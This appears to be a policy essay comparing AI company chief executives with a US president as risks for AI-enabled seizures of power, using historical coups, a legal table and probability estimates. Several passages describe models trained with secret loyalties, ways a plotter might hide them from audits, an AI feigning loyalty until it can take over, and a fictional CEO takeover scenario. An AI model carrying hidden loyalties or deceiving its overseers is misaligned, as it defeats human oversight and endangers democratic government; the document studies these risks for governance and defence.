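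It is hard to say how much this deterred his successors. The trial was punishing, and people who worked for the company saw that Parliament might call them to account. But the company conquered far more territory after 1784 than before, even though an act of that year had declared schemes of conquest in India contrary to the nation's wishes and honour. Richard Wellesley, governor-general from 1798 to 1805, was responsible for much of this expansion. His employers recalled him, but he never stood trial. Parliament ended company rule only in 1858, when it transferred the company's powers to the Crown after a huge rebellion.

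The example mainly shows that companies can hold state power. It doesn't provide a value of q for an AI company. The East India Company had a royal charter that let it wage war, many members of Parliament had a financial interest in it, and letters took about six months to reach Calcutta. Most importantly, its own government tolerated its conquest of a foreign country, whereas an executive who seized power at home would be attacking the government that licensed the company to exist.

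### Privately funded coups

Private plotters have more often tried to hire soldiers than to build a state. Their plots tend to leak because the plotters need to recruit strangers.

In 1934 a retired US Marine general, Smedley Butler, told a committee of the House of Representatives that a bond salesman named Gerald MacGuire had asked him to lead an army of veterans against President Roosevelt's government. Butler said wealthy businessmen would pay for it. The committee concluded that people had discussed and planned such an attempt, but historians still disagree about how serious it was. Nobody was prosecuted. If Butler's story was true, d was high, because he reported the people who tried to recruit him, and q was zero.

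Simon Mann, a former British special forces officer who had run mercenary companies, planned a coup in Equatorial Guinea, a small oil-producing country in central Africa. He intended to overthrow President Teodoro Obiang and install an exiled opposition politician, and his backers expected to profit from the country's oil. On 7 March 2004, Mann's plane landed in Harare to collect weapons, and Zimbabwean police arrested him and about 70 other men. Authorities in Equatorial Guinea arrested an advance party soon afterwards.

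South African intelligence had learned of the plan and warned Zimbabwe, and Britain's foreign secretary later admitted that his department had received reports of it in late January. Mann needed pilots, soldiers, investors and an arms dealer, and any of them could have revealed the plan.

Mann went to prison in Zimbabwe for trying to buy weapons illegally. In 2008 Zimbabwe handed him over to Equatorial Guinea, where a court sentenced him to more than 34 years. Obiang pardoned him in November 2009, so he served under six years in total. Mark Thatcher, the son of the former British prime minister, had paid for a helicopter. He pleaded guilty in South Africa in January 2005 to breaking a law against mercenary activity, though he maintained he had believed the helicopter was for an air ambulance business. The court fined him three million rand, about $500,000, and gave him a suspended prison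 sentence.

The man who carried out the weapons plan on the ground spent years in prison, while a rich man who helped finance it did not. That is worrying for AI, since a company leader might supply a coup with money or technology and claim to have misunderstood its purpose. Obiang took power in a 1979 coup, after which the previous ruler was executed. No court has tried Obiang for the coup.

In a more recent private attempt to seize power, Christian Malanga, an exiled former army captain, attacked government buildings in the Democratic Republic of Congo in May 2024, and security forces killed him. His American co-conspirators received death sentences, which were commuted to life imprisonment in April 2025.

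These cases are weak evidence about AI companies. They are famous, so they aren't a fair sample of private plots, and a plot that succeeded quietly might never have been recorded. Mann had seventy men, while a leading AI company has far greater resources. The cases do suggest that a plot is easier to stop when it depends on many people, as Mann's did. No chief executive of a major company has openly tried to seize power in an established democracy, so there are no past cases from which to estimate p, q or d for one.

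## Use the findings to rank company leaders and heads of state

No AI executive has openly tried to seize power in an established democracy, so a ranking has to start from what the law would do to each group. The table briefly answers the four questions about legal accountability for each of the six test acts. It covers American law as of December 2026, with the president as the head of state.

| Test act | Accused | Is it illegal? | Personal penalty? | Who can bring a case? | Can the accused stop it? |
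|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert favouritism | Company leader | Yes, if it deceives the company or its customers | Dismissal, damages or prison | Board, shareholders, customers, states, Justice Department | Partly, with a loyal board and a friendly president |
| | President | Unclear | Unlikely, unless the campaign arranged it | Justice Department, after the term | Yes, while in office |
| Reserving the strongest AI | Company leader | Usually not | None, unless it was for private gain | Board or shareholders | Rarely needs to |
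| | President | Usually not | None | Usually nobody | Rarely needs to |
| Misleading overseers | Company leader | Yes | Up to 20 years in prison | SEC, Justice Department, investors, states | Only federal cases, with the president's help |
| | President | Rarely, for statements to the public | Unlikely | Justice Department, after the term | Yes, while in office |
| Armed AI under one person | Company leader | Yes, unless it is a lawful sale to the government | Prison | Federal and state prosecutors | Only federal cases, with the president's help |
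| | President | Perhaps not | Unlikely | Justice Department, after the term | Yes, while in office |
| Emergency decree or postponed election | Company leader | Has no power to do it | Does not arise | Does not arise | Does not arise |
| | President | Some decrees are lawful, but moving a federal election is not | Unlikely | States and people harmed can sue to block it | No, but can appeal |
| Force to gain or keep office | Company leader | Yes | Prison or death | Federal and state prosecutors | By winning, or partly with a pardon |
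| | President | Yes | Prison, if the act was not official | Federal and state prosecutors, usually after the term | By winning |

A company leader risks a personal penalty for four of the six acts, and a president probably risks nothing in court for three of those four. This supports the claim that company leaders are less likely to seize power. But a plotter needs only one act that the law doesn't forbid, so which acts are allowed matters more than how many are forbidden.

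The most useful step toward a coup that the law leaves open to a company leader is keeping exclusive access to the strongest model. For a president, it may be putting armed AI under personal command. Davidson told AXRP that a president could complete a coup with loyal military AI alone and wouldn't need brilliant advice, because the plan is obvious once the robots obey. He found it "a lot less clear" that exclusive access would be enough by itself. The most obvious use of that access would be to work out how to get loyal systems into the government and the army, and a company leader who tried to install them would be doing something the law forbids.

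### Hidden loyalty and open loyalty

Davidson also compared company leaders with heads of state. A company has exclusive access to its own models by default, whereas a president would have to interfere heavily in a company's work to get it. But a company leader who wants the government's AI systems to obey them must keep that loyalty secret, while a president can demand loyal systems openly and claim that military command has always worked this way.

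A secret loyalty also has to stay hidden for years. Davidson imagined someone discovering a new testing method five years after a company trained a disloyal model, and trying it on a stored copy. To be safe, the plotter would have to lock away the old model, delete the training records and hope that no employee with better tools had already examined it. He thought a company leader might therefore expect to get caught if they tried this before quite late in the development of superintelligent AI.

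Federal charges usually have to be brought within five years, but a plotter discovered later might still be prosecuted. Each sale of the model under the same lie could count as a separate fraud, so a company still selling it would keep committing new offences.

Evidence is mixed on how easily testers would find a secret loyalty. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, reports that developers can already train openly available models to have secret loyalties that outsiders miss when they can only question the model. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* describes an experiment in which researchers planted a hidden goal in a model and asked several teams to find it. Only teams with access to the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its training data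 found it. A company leader can often refuse outsiders that access, but would find it much harder to refuse the company's own safety staff.

Cruder favouritism is easier to detect. The ICML paper mentions a commercial model that regularly consulted one person's views before answering some political questions. In July 2025, users noticed xAI's Grok 4 searching for Elon Musk's posts before answering such questions, and xAI changed the model's instructions.

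Even a well-hidden loyalty might not reach the weapons. Davidson expects the armed forces to use hundreds of specialised systems rather than let a chatbot control their drones. A company would have to secretly build its control into those systems while contractors reviewed the designs and military security staff looked for foreign spies. Partial success might be enough, though, because if 10% of the military systems obeyed the plotter and the other 90% did nothing in a constitutional crisis, nobody would stop the 10%.

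### Why the company leader has to hide

Most of the difficulty comes from the law, although the comparison sounds technical. A model that openly favours its maker is easier to build than one that hides its loyalty. The company leader hides the loyalty because the board could dismiss them, customers would leave, and prosecutors could charge them with fraud. The loyalty most needs to stay hidden from the armed forces, because a company leader has no lawful claim to command an army.

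The president can act openly because of a legal argument that may be wrong. Davidson thinks the Constitution is clearly meant to limit a president's control of the military, but the framers did not foresee robot soldiers, and he is not confident that the text forbids a robot army that obeys one person. If Congress required military AI to refuse unlawful orders and judges upheld the law, a president who wanted loyal robots would have to hide their loyalty too.

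The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, points out that the government bodies able to test advanced AI models are all in the executive branch. They have strong reason to check models for loyalty to a company or a foreign state, but little reason to check for loyalty to the president. AI companies also depend on the executive branch for chip export licences, antitrust decisions and contracts. In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with four of them. A company might therefore build what it thinks officials want without being asked. The think tank wants Congress to have its own evaluator, perhaps in the Government Accountability Office, which answers to Congress.

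### Reasons to rank company leaders first

Davidson himself thinks few checks constrain AI company CEOs in practice, and parts of the table overstate how well the law does so. For example, it lists the board as an enforcer, but a founder who chooses the board has little to fear from it.

Companies' clean record in rich democracies isn't much comfort either. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, asked why arms manufacturers have never used their own fighter planes to stage a coup. Davidson knew of no such case and gave two reasons. Weapons need soldiers, whom the military trains and who are committed to the rule of law, and several manufacturers would all have to collude. Autonomous weapons could remove the need for soldiers, and if one company's AI designed most of the weapons, that company would not need to collude with others.

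The law may also be too slow. In AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, a fictional scenario from October 2025, a chief executive starts thinking about secret loyalties in July 2027 and orders them in August. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not take effect for 18 months. A judge could issue an order within days, but only if somebody knew what was happening.

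Researchers often propose that government AI should refuse illegal orders. Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* explains that the law puts duties on persons, and AI systems aren't persons, so they currently have no laws to follow. Lawmakers would first have to decide which duties apply to AI. This gap helps a president at least as much as a company leader, because a drone doesn't commit a crime by obeying an illegal order, as a soldier would.

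Faegre Drinker's *Artificial Intelligence Briefing* (2026) mentions a report from that summer that the White House might consider an independent regulator for AI models. Such a regulator would be a real check on companies but a poor one on the president, because after *Trump v. Slaughter* the president could probably dismiss whoever ran it.

### Power without a coup

In the AI Futures Project's scenario, a company's chief executive takes power without an open coup. He uses an unmonitored AI system to make all the company's later models secretly loyal to him. The government then takes over much of the decision-making, but too late, and gives his company its rivals' computing power. The AI makes him popular, a political ally becomes president, and he ends up governing as an adviser while the president keeps the title.

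An American prosecutor could have charged him fairly early, because he deceived his company and its customers and presumably lied to federal officials. A conspiracy charge would be harder, because the employees who gave him access thought they were helping to catch spies and his real accomplices were copies of an AI. By the time he is an adviser, most of what the public can see is legal. The government also helps him by using the president's powers under the Defense Production Act to sideline his competitors.

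The project's team members estimate a 2% to 20% chance that a chief executive uses AI to become dictator, if AI systems don't take over by themselves first. The range would be higher if they counted small groups. Davidson's rough estimate of the chance of an AI takeover is 10%, which makes the unconditional range 1.8% to 18%. That range is too wide to settle a ranking, and the team gives no matching figure for presidents.

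The scenario also assumes that developers can give AI systems the goals they want while nobody else can check those goals, and the AI Futures Project admits that these assumptions are in tension. One company must have a commanding lead and a chief executive who is hungry for power. The project thinks that a suitably worried government could prevent this kind of plot, and that this would be considerably easier than preventing AI systems from developing bad goals of their own.

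A chief executive also faces a deterrent outside the law, because an AI that is secretly loyal to them looks the same from the outside as one that is only pretending to be until it can take over itself. Filan suggested that a rich, comfortable executive wouldn't accept even a one in 20 chance of such a takeover. Davidson doubted this because a company that has already decided its model is safe enough to sell may not think a secret loyalty adds much danger. A president with an openly loyal AI army runs the same risk but can let many experts inspect the army.

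Other routes to power may involve no crime. In her interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar described a scenario in which America still holds elections, but party officials choose candidates with the help of biased AI from big technology companies. In this scenario, most people have no job and vote for whoever offers the best state benefits, while a handful of rich people decide foreign policy and investment. She also described a company growing fast enough to end up with most of the world's production, though she thinks this would need a very rapid acceleration in AI progress.

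These gradual routes favour company leaders, who have the wealth and the models. They also give voters and legislators more time to react. Some of them fall outside the claim that executives are less likely to stage a coup, because someone who becomes extremely influential by lawful means hasn't necessarily seized state power illegitimately, however bad the result. That claim could therefore be right even if executives are the most likely to end up in charge.

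### How researchers divide

Hadshar reports that among researchers who worry mostly about deliberate seizures of power, some fear a chief executive most and others fear a head of state. When Qureshi asked whether to trust unrestrained companies or an extremely powerful government, Hadshar said there was no robust answer.

People disagree about whether the US government or Google would make the less bad dictator. Those who choose Google tend to think that governments are inefficient and have bad incentives, and that a company would at least be competent. Those who choose the government point to elections and to checks that they consider more robust than any on companies. Neither answer shows which is more likely to seize power, and a competent organisation might be better at seizing power as well as at ruling.

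Hadshar's examples show why the disagreement matters for policy. Audits that search models for secret loyalties make a company coup harder. But they would also remove a shutdown mechanism that a well-meaning company might have hidden in its systems in case a government used them to seize power. She worries that this would shift the risk from one group to another without reducing it.

### An illustrative estimate

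Davidson used a quick calculation to estimate about a 10% chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States. He gave each of two steps, which he thought weren't particularly likely, a probability of about 40%, multiplied them to get 16%, and rounded down. He then wondered whether the total should be higher, since a coup could come from a company leader or a president and the two risks might add up. He didn't divide the 10% between them.

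Suppose that, before accounting for the law's greater hold on company leaders, they and the president each have a 5% chance of seizing power. If that hold halves the company leaders' chance to 2.5% and leaves the president's at 5%, the president is twice as likely to seize power. The even split and the halving are both invented, so the table changes one assumption at a time to show how the result changes.

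| Assumption | Company leader | President | More likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 2.5% | 5% | President |
| Company route is 30% of the original risk | 1.5% | 7% | President |
| Company route is 70% of the original risk | 3.5% | 3% | Company leader |
| Law cuts the company route by only a tenth | 4.5% | 5% | President |
| Law cuts the company route by nine-tenths | 0.5% | 5% | President |
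| Rivals are level, which cuts the company route to a third | 0.8% | 5% | President |
| One company is far ahead, which triples its route | 7.5% | 5% | Company leader |

The calculation behind every row is the same. If *s* is the company route's share of the original risk, *L* is the fraction left after the law has had its effect, and *T* is the effect of the company's technical lead, then:

company risk / president's risk = s / (1 − s) × L × T

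Company leaders rank first when the result is above 1. Davidson's 10% isn't in the formula, so the ranking would be the same whether the true total were 1% or 30%.

If the original risk is split evenly and the technical lead doesn't change, the law can't put company leaders first, because even weak law would at most leave the two groups level. If the law halved the risk from the company route, company leaders would rank first only if that route began with more than two-thirds of the total risk, or if it began with half and a technical lead more than doubled its chance.

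The size of the leading company's technical lead probably affects the ranking most, because its plausible range is so wide. Hadshar notes that a president could get loyal military AI even if several equally good companies were competing to supply it, unless the companies acted together to prevent it. A company coup using secretly loyal AI is more worrying when one supplier is far ahead, because the armed forces may have no other AI good enough to check its work. Davidson thinks even two separate companies would help a lot. Each could audit the other's models, and one company's AI could be able to shut down a robot that the other's AI controlled. If that worked well, the company route might shrink to much less than a third.

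A big lead would also weaken the law, since auditors with worse AI would miss more. If the lead tripled the company's risk and the law then cut it by only a fifth instead of a half, that risk would be 12%, against 5% for the president. However, a president could take control of the leading company. If the lead raised the president's risk by half and the law still halved the company's tripled risk, both would be 7.5%.

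There are several reasons to distrust even the starting case:

- Davidson presumably allowed for the law already when he chose 10%, so halving the company route may count some of its effect twice.
- Company leaders differ. The law might cut the risk from one whose board can dismiss them by much more than half, and the risk from a founder who controls the votes by much less.
- The law might have little effect on someone whose odds are very good, as the deterrence model showed.
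- Some plots would involve both. Suppose they make up 4 of the 10 percentage points, and the law halves only the 3 points for company leaders acting alone, because a friendly president protects the others. A company leader would then take part in 5.5 points of the risk and a president in 7, which is a much smaller gap than two to one.

It also matters whether the ranking compares groups or individuals. If five company leaders shared the 2.5% equally, each would have a 0.5% chance, a tenth of the president's. But the leader of the most advanced company, or one whom nobody could dismiss, would have most of the 2.5%.

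### Emergency powers count once

Sorting the evidence into means, motive and opportunity makes it easy to count a president's emergency powers twice. They are means because they provide troops, money or control of communications, and they also look like opportunity because the president can use them without waiting for Congress. Since a single decree can provide both, the estimate of the chance of a coup should include its effect only once.

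In the starting case, the 5% estimate for the president already includes the advantage of acting under claimed authority, because Davidson's scenario depends on it. Doubling the estimate to allow for emergency powers would count that advantage twice. The resulting 10% would make a president seem four times as likely as a company leader to seize power, instead of twice as likely.

If Congress could remove both the means and the opportunity by repealing one power, they count as one advantage. The Insurrection Act and the Defense Production Act are separate laws, so a president could gain an advantage from each.

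The same mistake can exaggerate the danger from companies. Exclusive access gives a company leader a better planner and makes the leader harder to catch. In the 12% example above, the tripling should cover only the better planning, because the weaker effect of the law already accounts for the lower chance of getting caught.

### Less likely than a president, but still dangerous

Company leaders can also pose a serious risk while ranking below a president. In the starting case they rank second, with a 2.5% chance (one in 40) of taking over the United States. That is too high for an outcome that might be permanent, even if the chance for a president is twice as high.

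A ranking can also change without the lower-ranked group becoming more dangerous. Suppose Congress required military AI to refuse unlawful orders, and this cut the president's risk from 5% to 2%. Company leaders would then rank first, with their risk unchanged at 2.5%, and the country would be safer. If lawmakers then weakened the law on company leaders because everyone had been told those leaders were the safer group, their risk could return to 5%, and the total risk would be almost as high as it was at the start.
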